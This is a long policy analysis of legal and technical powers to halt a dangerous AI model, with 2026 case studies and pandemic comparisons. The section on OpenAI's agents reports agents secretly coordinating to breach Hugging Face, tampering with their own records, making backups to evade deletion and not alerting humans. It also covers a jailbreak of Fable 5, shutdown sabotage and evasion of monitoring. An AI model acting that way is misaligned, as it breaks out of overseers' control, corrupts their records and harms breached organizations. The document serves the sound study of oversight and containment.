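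The European Union has the clearest statutory power over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait.

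These are mainly powers to halt release. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. It is unclear how far the Commission could go against a powerful model that a company uses only internally. If the Monday developer never offered its model in Europe, the Commission would have little to withdraw. Although the law mentions recall, the Commission could not in practice recall weights that people had already downloaded.

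The United Kingdom has no AI statute that provides for a halt, so ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The act allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to, for example, the energy supply, provided the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, which might cover training, internal use and release. Ministers can make the regulations quickly, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. They also apply only within the UK, so ministers could order researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters to stop work but could not order Google to switch off anything in its US data centers.

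In China, the 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities order a provider to suspend a public service in serious cases, but they do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. The Emergency Response Law is broader and lets governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse, although it was not written with model tests in mind. Chinese officials also have considerable informal influence over companies, and the leadership could probably get a laboratory to stop training within hours. Deciding which ministry should act would probably take longer.

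### Shutdown powers in the proposals

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). DHS would have to order the developer to act because it could not halt the model itself. The developer would have to carry out the order and maintain the technical means to cut off users, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

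Before issuing an order, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate, so the government might start by limiting access. Possible triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The developer would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the weights and records, and federal officials could inspect its premises to verify compliance.

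These provisions would do very little about Monday's model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The model in the example is unreleased, broke into the replica during a test, and did what the testers told it to do. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no such earnings, so coverage might depend on whether successive versions count as one system.

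The penalties would burden smaller companies more. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, about fifteen times what a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in each day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than the penalty each day, so it could afford to keep a model running for a week while its lawyers challenged the order, although defying the government would have other consequences.

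Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also worried that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His first objection is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes but weaker for a model that a company keeps using for weeks, because an order on the third day could still stop most of the use.

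California Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill requiring kill switches, presented recommendations on 18 November that go further. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the company could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

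Whether this would cover the Monday case depends on the word "imminent". If a model could attack a power grid but had not been instructed to, the developer would argue that no attack was imminent. The state could answer that hundreds of engineers had access to the model. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the panel also proposed a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. That might be a better basis for halting internal use if the model was writing code for the next one.

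| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What an official could halt | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Release in the EU; internal use is doubtful | Normally at least ten working days; faster if urgent |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Law; not written for AI | Possibly training, internal use and release within the UK | Potentially the same day |
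| Chinese rules on generative AI and emergencies | Law | Public release; other activities through emergency powers or informal pressure | Probably hours after a decision |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force; participation is voluntary | Nothing | Up to 30 days of access before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Nothing | None set |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Use of some released models after an incident | As soon as practicable after an order |
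| California shutdown power | Proposed | Dangerous models, if "imminent" covers the case | Immediate, with court review afterwards |

California's legislators return on 7 December and can then introduce bills. In Washington, Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. His bill is still in committee, and DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write its rules. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting, audit and transparency requirements. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since suggested keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but she has not published new text.

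Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favors stronger regulation, thinks kill switches might attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. He counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If all of them voted for a bill, they would still need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Kill switches have supporters in both parties, but it would be hard to get that many Republicans to vote against their own president.

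### Cutting off the computing power

If a company rents its chips, the data-center operator could cut off access by suspending its account or disconnecting the machines. Cloud contracts commonly let providers suspend customers who create security risks, so the operator would not need a new law. But a provider usually cannot tell that a customer's model has learned to attack power grids. It would have to hear this from the developer, an employee or the government, and might face a claim for breach of contract if it acted on a wrong warning.

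Google, Meta and xAI run much of their own computing, so for them the operator is also the developer. Other companies spread their work across several providers. If only one provider cut off the Monday developer, the company could move the model to another within hours. A government that wanted to use this method would have to know everywhere the company had machines, and some of them might be abroad.

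Disconnecting the machines is also a crude way to halt a model. It can stop training, internal use and public services at the same time, including older and safer models that run on the same chips and that a hospital might depend on. To limit this disruption, the Kill Switch Act would let the government require a developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. However, the Act would place the duty to shut down on the company operating the AI, so a data-center owner who only rented out the building would still be making a private decision about whether to disconnect the machines.

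### Checking that a halt holds

A rival government will want proof that the machines have stopped, which is harder to produce than an order to stop them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists 35 measures that governments could use to restrict or halt AI work. By their preliminary estimate, 15 are highly ready, meaning that no technological obstacle remains, 12 would take significant effort, and 8 lack even working prototypes.

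Inspectors first have to know where the advanced chips are, which requires shipment records and visits to data centers. They then have to decide which sites are large enough to matter and distinguish forbidden work from permitted work at those sites. They also need some way to keep the weights and the training method from reaching places they do not watch.

| Measure | MIRI rating | Use after Monday |
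|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shows which sites could train a rival model |
| Periodic data-center inspections | High | Confirms that the declared chips are there |
| Restrictions at the data center, such as limits on links between chips | High | Makes a large training run difficult |
| Keeping chips in a few declared data centers | Medium | Reduces the number of sites to watch |
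| Security for model weights | Medium | Keeps the halted model from running elsewhere |
| Software that monitors computing tasks | Low | Might detect forbidden use, but a developer could subvert it |
| Controls built into the chips | Low | Could enforce limits without an inspector present |

Governments may be unable to use even a highly rated measure immediately. Inspectors know how to count the machines in a data center, but American and Chinese inspectors have no right to enter each other's. The MIRI team urges governments to start tracking chips internationally now, because tracking gets harder as chips accumulate in unrecorded locations.

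A halt to training is easier to verify than a halt to internal use. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks. A company that uses a finished model internally to write code may need far fewer chips, and from outside the building this work looks much like serving ordinary customers. To confirm that internal use had stopped, an inspector would have to see what the machines were running, and the developer would object that this exposed its secrets.

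A complete shutdown is the easiest halt to verify, because a data center with its chips switched off uses very little electricity, but it is also the most expensive. Two governments that had to agree within days would probably have to choose between a complete shutdown they could verify and a narrow halt they would have to trust each other to observe.

The MIRI team's "Last-minute Wake-up" plan is for governments that act only after serious harm. They would first contain the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. They would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because such methods could let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. Some of the measures the plan relies on do not exist yet, so a government that waited for the emergency would have to invent them during the halt.

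A different plan would stop the production of advanced chips. Rivals could verify this halt more easily because chip factories are few, enormous and fragile. It might slow AI development for a long time, but it wouldn't affect the chips the Monday developer already has.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

Everything so far assumes that the halted developer has the only copy of the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Copying would leave the original in place, so the developer might not notice.

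A company that offers a model as an online service can cut off every customer by stopping the service. When it publishes the weights instead, people download their own copies. Removing the file from its website only prevents new downloads. The company has no list of all the copies and no connection to the machines that run them. People who have copies can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

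Two measures on MIRI's list would address this directly: developers could build models that run only on particular chips, or models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous uses. MIRI rates both as low in readiness. Governments could still monitor cloud providers for suspicious use and require customers to prove their identity. This would make a stolen copy less convenient to use at scale, though a thief with a small cluster of private machines could ignore such checks.

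As last resorts against an AI system that has spread across personal computers, the MIRI team suggests research into cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, and switching off parts of the power grid, though it doubts whether any of them would work. In the Monday case, a government that switched off the grid would also cause some of the harm the attacker intended.

Even an immediate halt by the developer may come too late if the model has already been stolen. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He offers no direct evidence, but Monday's model was on the company's machines for at least three weeks before anyone ran the test, and a thief could have copied it at any point. If that happened, the developer would stop using the model while somebody else continued to use it.

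Deleting the weights after the halt would prevent later theft, but it would also destroy what investigators need to understand how the ability arose. The Kill Switch Act would require preservation, and the more sensible rule may be to keep one encrypted copy on machines with no outside connection.

### How many powers a halt needs at once

In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated. The team described each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing the spread of a model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, raters asked whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. If a government had each of the 12 capabilities with an independent probability of 0.9, it would have all of them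 with probability 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

The raters also judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. The capabilities that helped in most scenarios were general ones, such as mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, but these rarely decided the outcome. The ability to contain a deployed model was decisive most often, in about a third of the scenarios. A government would therefore be unwise to prepare only by improving its contacts.

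Because there were so few raters, the figure of 12 is better evidence that a halt can depend on many things at once than it is a count of what any government lacks. The figure also may not apply on Monday, when the model has a dangerous cyber ability but remains under its developer's control, because the team found that existing institutions could handle more of the work in cyber scenarios. If the model escaped on Tuesday, the government would face a loss-of-control problem and need more powers than it had on Monday.

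### A halt in two countries, hour by hour

The following timeline is invented. It assumes the laws of late November 2026, a cooperative American developer, a second American developer with nearly the same ability, and a Chinese laboratory about a month behind. It also assumes that nobody has stolen the weights.

| Hour | Washington | Beijing | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday, 7 a.m. | The first developer halts internal use of its model |
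| 4 | Monday, 10 p.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | It halts training of the successor and isolates the weights |
| 15 | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 10 p.m. | It calls CAISSI voluntarily |
| 38 | Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 p.m. | CAISSI has repeated the break-in, and officials accept the result |
| 42 | Wednesday, noon | Thursday, 1 a.m. | The second developer's model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts; the company postpones release but keeps training |
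| 48 | Wednesday, 6 p.m. | Thursday, 7 a.m. | An American diplomat warns the Chinese foreign ministry |
| 60 | Thursday, 6 a.m. | Thursday, 7 p.m. | Chinese officials ask for test logs and proof that American companies have stopped |
| 84 | Friday, 6 a.m. | Friday, 7 p.m. | Washington sends a summary without the logs |
| 95 | Friday, 5 p.m. | Saturday, 6 a.m. | The second developer and the Chinese laboratory are still training |

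The first four hours go well because one company can make every decision. The halt first stalls at hour 42. The second developer has postponed its release, which is a small sacrifice because the model was not ready. Its managers worry that halting training would let others catch up, and its lawyers advise against promising the first developer anything. Federal officials can ask the company to stop but have no clear power to order it to. California's proposed order might apply to the company if it were law and a two percent success rate counted as imminent danger.

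This delay causes a second one in Beijing. The request at hour 60 is reasonable, and Washington could meet part of it by inviting Chinese inspectors to see the first developer's idle machines, but the two governments have no procedure for such a visit. Washington cannot offer a halt by all American developers because one of them is still training. The Chinese government could probably stop its laboratory by early Saturday morning, but an American company would still be training.

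## How developers and governments responded in 2026

Nobody has yet had to carry out a halt like the one in that timeline. But several events in 2026 tested parts of a response, and enough dates are public to measure how long some steps took. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. In June, the US government made the company withdraw a related model. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, and developers paused some of their own work.

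### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real case to a sudden capability jump. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and its *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in test scores. Staff had begun using an early version 42 days earlier, on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review. The engineers in the Monday case had used their model for half as long.

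The British government could check the claim itself because its AI Security Institute had early access to the model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

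A seemingly steady rise from 16 steps to 22 can produce an apparent jump from no complete attacks to three if a few steps are much harder than the others. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of its attempts and have only a 9 percent chance of finishing none in ten. Opus 4.6 finished none, which is weak evidence that it kept getting stuck at particular obstacles, much as the older model in the Monday case never got past the login page.

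The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The model failed a second simulation involving operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part.

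Five weeks later, the institute published results for a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement from three completions to six could easily be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37 percent of the time. The industrial result is more informative because no model had completed that simulation before. It is also closer to Monday's break-in than anything in the April results.

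Whether this was a sudden capability jump depends on what the institute had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. GPT-5.5's performance also shows that a rival was close behind.

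### Who acted on the warning

Anthropic limited the model's release and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The organizations were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

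By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. On 6 October, it opened a program that offered qualified security professionals three levels of access and also covered a later Mythos model. Anthropic therefore loosened the restriction in stages over 26 weeks. The restriction applied to release, and Anthropic's own staff had been using the model throughout the weeks before the announcement.

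Outside the company, financial officials were the first to react. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. A law firm's note on Columbia Law School's blog (2026) dates the meeting to 7 April, the day of the announcement. They could move quickly partly because Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. It also helped that most of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for other meetings.

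Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives three days later. By 13 April, the Bank of England was preparing its own discussions. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group the Bank had convened met on 22 April and declared the British financial sector "prepared". Wallstreetcn's *After the US, UK Financial Regulators Will Discuss Anthropic's New Model Risk* (2026) called this activity rare coordination among the three countries. The meetings look more like separate reactions to the same news, because each included officials and bankers from only one country.

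The Financial Stability Board, which links regulators and central banks from the largest economies, did more to connect governments. Its representatives discussed Mythos Preview during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and it began collecting information from members to share more widely. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the aim was for everyone to work "with the right information", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Officials also worried that banks outside the United States were at a disadvantage because few of them could use the model. A foreign regulator could learn of the danger within two weeks while its banks still could not search their own systems with the model that had revealed it.

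The Financial Stability Board took much longer to warn the G20's finance ministers. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, published the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) on 31 August, 146 days after the announcement. In it, he warned that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He also asked authorities to support the safe release of models, according to a Board press release (Financial Stability Board, 2026), and told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reportedly hacked outside organizations.

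Diplomats were even slower to respond. Shared alarm over the model helped revive talks about a US-China channel, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the two governments did not agree to set one up until September.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

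The order followed a report in which researchers at Amazon described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards, and that Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

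Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a suspension. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that each could reproduce the demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit attackers, who could use other models instead. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

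The government reversed itself in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious ways around their safeguards. Lutnick might have lifted the controls because the danger had been exaggerated or because Anthropic had dealt with it, so the reversal does not settle who was right in June.

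### What the Fable 5 order could and could not halt

Commerce told the company in a confidential letter that it now needed an export license. The department had fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But it had never been known to use export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

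The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the two provisions cited concerns military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The department could reply that a rival might train a copy on enough of those answers. The essay argues that this reply is not very convincing, because the rules already distinguish finished software from its source code, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the code from the software.

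A customer sued on 23 June, and a week later the department lifted the controls. A company facing a permanent ban would have more reason to fight in court than one expecting a settlement within weeks, so the order's success in June is weak evidence of how long such a power would last.

The letter would have been of limited use on Monday, because the order mainly halted release. It also partly halted internal use by covering Anthropic's foreign employees, but American employees could continue using both models. A similar letter to the Monday developer would keep its foreign engineers away from the unreleased model while their American colleagues kept working with it. The legal argument would be stronger for those engineers than it was for Fable 5's customers, because an engineer who handles the weights has access to the technology itself.

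Commerce could move quickly partly because it consulted few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. Unlike an ordinary license decision, such a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself and pointed to CAISSI, then under its previous name, as the body where such assessments are done.

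Defenders of central authority can fairly cite this case. One national department stopped the release of a model worldwide within a day, without needing any foreign government to agree. The case also illustrates the main objection to their argument. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the department withdrew a widely used product over a minor finding, and nobody with a different view had to look at the evidence first. A second institute could have repeated the demonstration on weaker models over the weekend.

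CNAS recommends a similar check, in which CAISSI and the National Security Agency would have a standing procedure to receive such reports, reproduce the technique, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before anyone decided on a response. Anthropic has proposed its own severity scale and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both proposals are sensible, but a scale for judging ways around safeguards would not help officials judge a new ability like Monday's.

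### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

On 18 June, six days into the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days later, on 10 September. If OpenAI knew from the start, it waited more than five times the 15 days that California allows for reporting incidents covered by its law. If OpenAI found out only in September, the problem was slow detection, which a stricter reporting deadline would not have fixed.

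The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, became known sooner because the victim noticed it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had been over for a week by then, so OpenAI's response could not have ended it. The independent organizations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

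These agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities at the time. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the incident with one that began in May, when other OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming website. In both cases, the agents were supposed to work without contacting one another but found a way to communicate. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

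Simon works in security at Microsoft and previously studied crisis informatics, which covers how people communicate in disasters. Research in that field has found that people who lose their usual means of communication gather on whatever channel remains and improvise leaders and rules there. He argues that the agents behaved similarly. In July, for example, one agent came to direct hundreds of others although nobody had given it that role. He relies on published investigations because he had no access to the full records, and the investigators warn that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated.

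The paper's most useful idea is that a group can coordinate well, hold true beliefs or stay within its authority without doing the other two. Many of the agents believed that an automated scorer would inspect the records of their work to see whether they had solved the task legitimately, but it never did. They had got the idea from a document and repeated it to one another, so they came to agree more without gaining any evidence. Some began signing their messages cryptographically, which could show who had sent a claim but not whether it was true.

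The same distinction applies to the people overseeing such systems. Three safety institutes that confirm a danger by reading the same company report have only one piece of evidence. Simon earlier studied WhatsApp rumors that spread after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers. People trusted one rumor more because its wording resembled an official announcement, and official spokespeople never corrected any of the false ones. Officials could make a similar mistake by trusting a warning because it came over an authenticated line.

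These incidents also suggest that developers do not always see danger first, because their records help little if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI had nearly all the evidence about its agents, but Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it. In the earlier incident, the website's moderator was already deleting the agents' pages while the agents made backups. None of the agents alerted a person, and only a handful considered it. Some tried to alter their records, and the investigators found successful tampering in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined.

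Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened.

### The developers' pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, developers halted several kinds of work. OpenAI described its two training pauses in August in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported the first and last items in the table, ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay, and the Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's broad pause in September. Reinforcement learning, listed in the table, trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

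| Developer | Made public | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met them |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Training: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Training: its largest planned run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | External cyber evaluations, and training in riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training |
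| Meta | 15 September | Release of a Muse model | A delay of unstated length |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinite |

OpenAI stopped work on its newest models more than once without waiting for its rivals. But the August pauses were short, and the company still began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September pause was much broader because it covered both training the models and running them with tools, which would include a good deal of internal use.

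OpenAI also seems to have reacted faster the second time. It announced its August training pause 29 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack, though the pause may have begun earlier. The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. If so, OpenAI announced the pause within five days of the incident. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer, in which case the delay was longer.

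No company in the table paused in response to a rival's pause. Anthropic paused after its own models' break-ins. Mark Zuckerberg attributed Meta's delay to safety and security concerns about its own model, but implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's broadest pause. The announcement is little evidence of restraint, though it does not show what Google was training.

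The closest thing to a coordinated response was a pair of promises to allow outside inspection. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Such evaluators could have made a joint pause easier to arrange by checking for each company whether the other had really stopped, but neither company promised to stop whenever the other did.

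### Containment or luck

The intervals below are in days. A delay marked "at most" runs from an earlier date than the moment someone first recognized the danger.

| Event | Step | From and to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Detection and reporting | First internal use to the warning to US banks | At most 42 |
| Mythos Preview | Contact between governments | Announcement to discussion among the Financial Stability Board's members | At most 13 |
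| Fable 5 | Detection and reporting | Release to the government's order | 3 |
| Fable 5 | Halt to release | Order to the company's suspension | Less than 1 |
| Hugging Face | Detection | Start of the attack to the victim's disclosure | At most 5 |
| Hugging Face | Detection | Start of the attack to OpenAI's tracing it | 9 |
| Medicare | Detection and reporting | Breach to the government's learning of it | 84 |

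A supporter of decentralized governance can point out that somebody acted in each case. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave defenders a head start, a British institute measured the danger, and finance officials in three countries warned their banks within about two weeks. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline in an evening. After the Hugging Face attack, the victim published an account, outsiders investigated, and the developer paused. No central authority planned these responses, and different bodies did the parts they were best placed to do.

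One could just as easily describe the same events as mild ones that people handled late and separately. Anthropic chose to disclose what Mythos Preview could do, but a more secretive company could have kept using it without disclosing it. Governments learned of the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened. Officials took their strongest action over a contested weakness in Fable 5, while the agents that actually broke into a company's systems led mainly to pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself. Washington spent 18 days negotiating over one developer's safeguards, and during that time another developer's agents were inside an allied government's portal.

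The outcomes alone don't show which reading is right, because weak institutions also get through most mild events. Suppose a good response system contains 99 percent of mild events and a poor one contains 90 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees four mild events contained, should raise the probability of a good system only from 50 to about 59 percent. (The percentages are invented, and the four events were not really independent.) The delays are better evidence, since an 84-day silence would be dangerous in a severe case even if it did little harm in this one.

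The delays support the pessimistic reading for detection and reporting when agents act outside a developer's control, but not for every step. Warnings about Mythos Preview spread quickly once the developer decided to give them. The halt to release was the fastest of the four steps, and in the Fable 5 case, finding out whether the halt had been justified took the longest.

Mythos Preview resembles a true capability jump because it exceeded a forecast its evaluators had already revised upward, and people outside the company could confirm this. Unlike in the Monday case, defenders could use the same ability to find and repair flaws before that ability spread. A government warned about a model that could design a new pathogen might have no equivalent of a software patch.

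Fable 5 was a dispute about safeguards on an ability officials already knew about. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins were accidents, though the July attack may also have revealed a new ability, since few people had planned for hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organizing an intrusion together. In each case the developer still controlled the weights and could switch the model off once it understood what was happening. The only government order mainly halted a release, and it applied to one cooperative American company. It therefore provides no evidence about whether governments could make several developers halt training or internal use before a new ability spread to a company that refused.

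## What pandemics show about coordination without a central authority

Disease outbreaks have often forced many governments to respond at once to a danger that began in a single country. No AI incident has done that yet. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, coordinates the governments' responses. It can warn and advise, but it cannot order a country to close its border or isolate its patients. In a treaty called the International Health Regulations, governments have agreed in advance who must warn whom, and how soon. AI has no equivalent, so the history of these rules is some of the best evidence about what an advance agreement can do in an emergency.

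### How the alarm works

International health rules used to cover only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) extended them to any event that might become an international emergency, even if nobody knows the cause yet. They took effect in 2007. A warning should pass through five steps:

1. A hospital or local health office notices unusual illness or deaths and tells higher officials.
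2. National officials assess an urgent event within 48 hours, using a decision tool in Annex 2 of the Regulations.
3. If the event might be an international emergency, the country's national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. WHO's director-general calls an emergency committee of experts, and the affected country can present its views.
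5. The director-general considers the committee's advice, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", and issues recommendations.

The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* in Annex 2 lists four diseases that a government must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, any new subtype of human influenza, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes.

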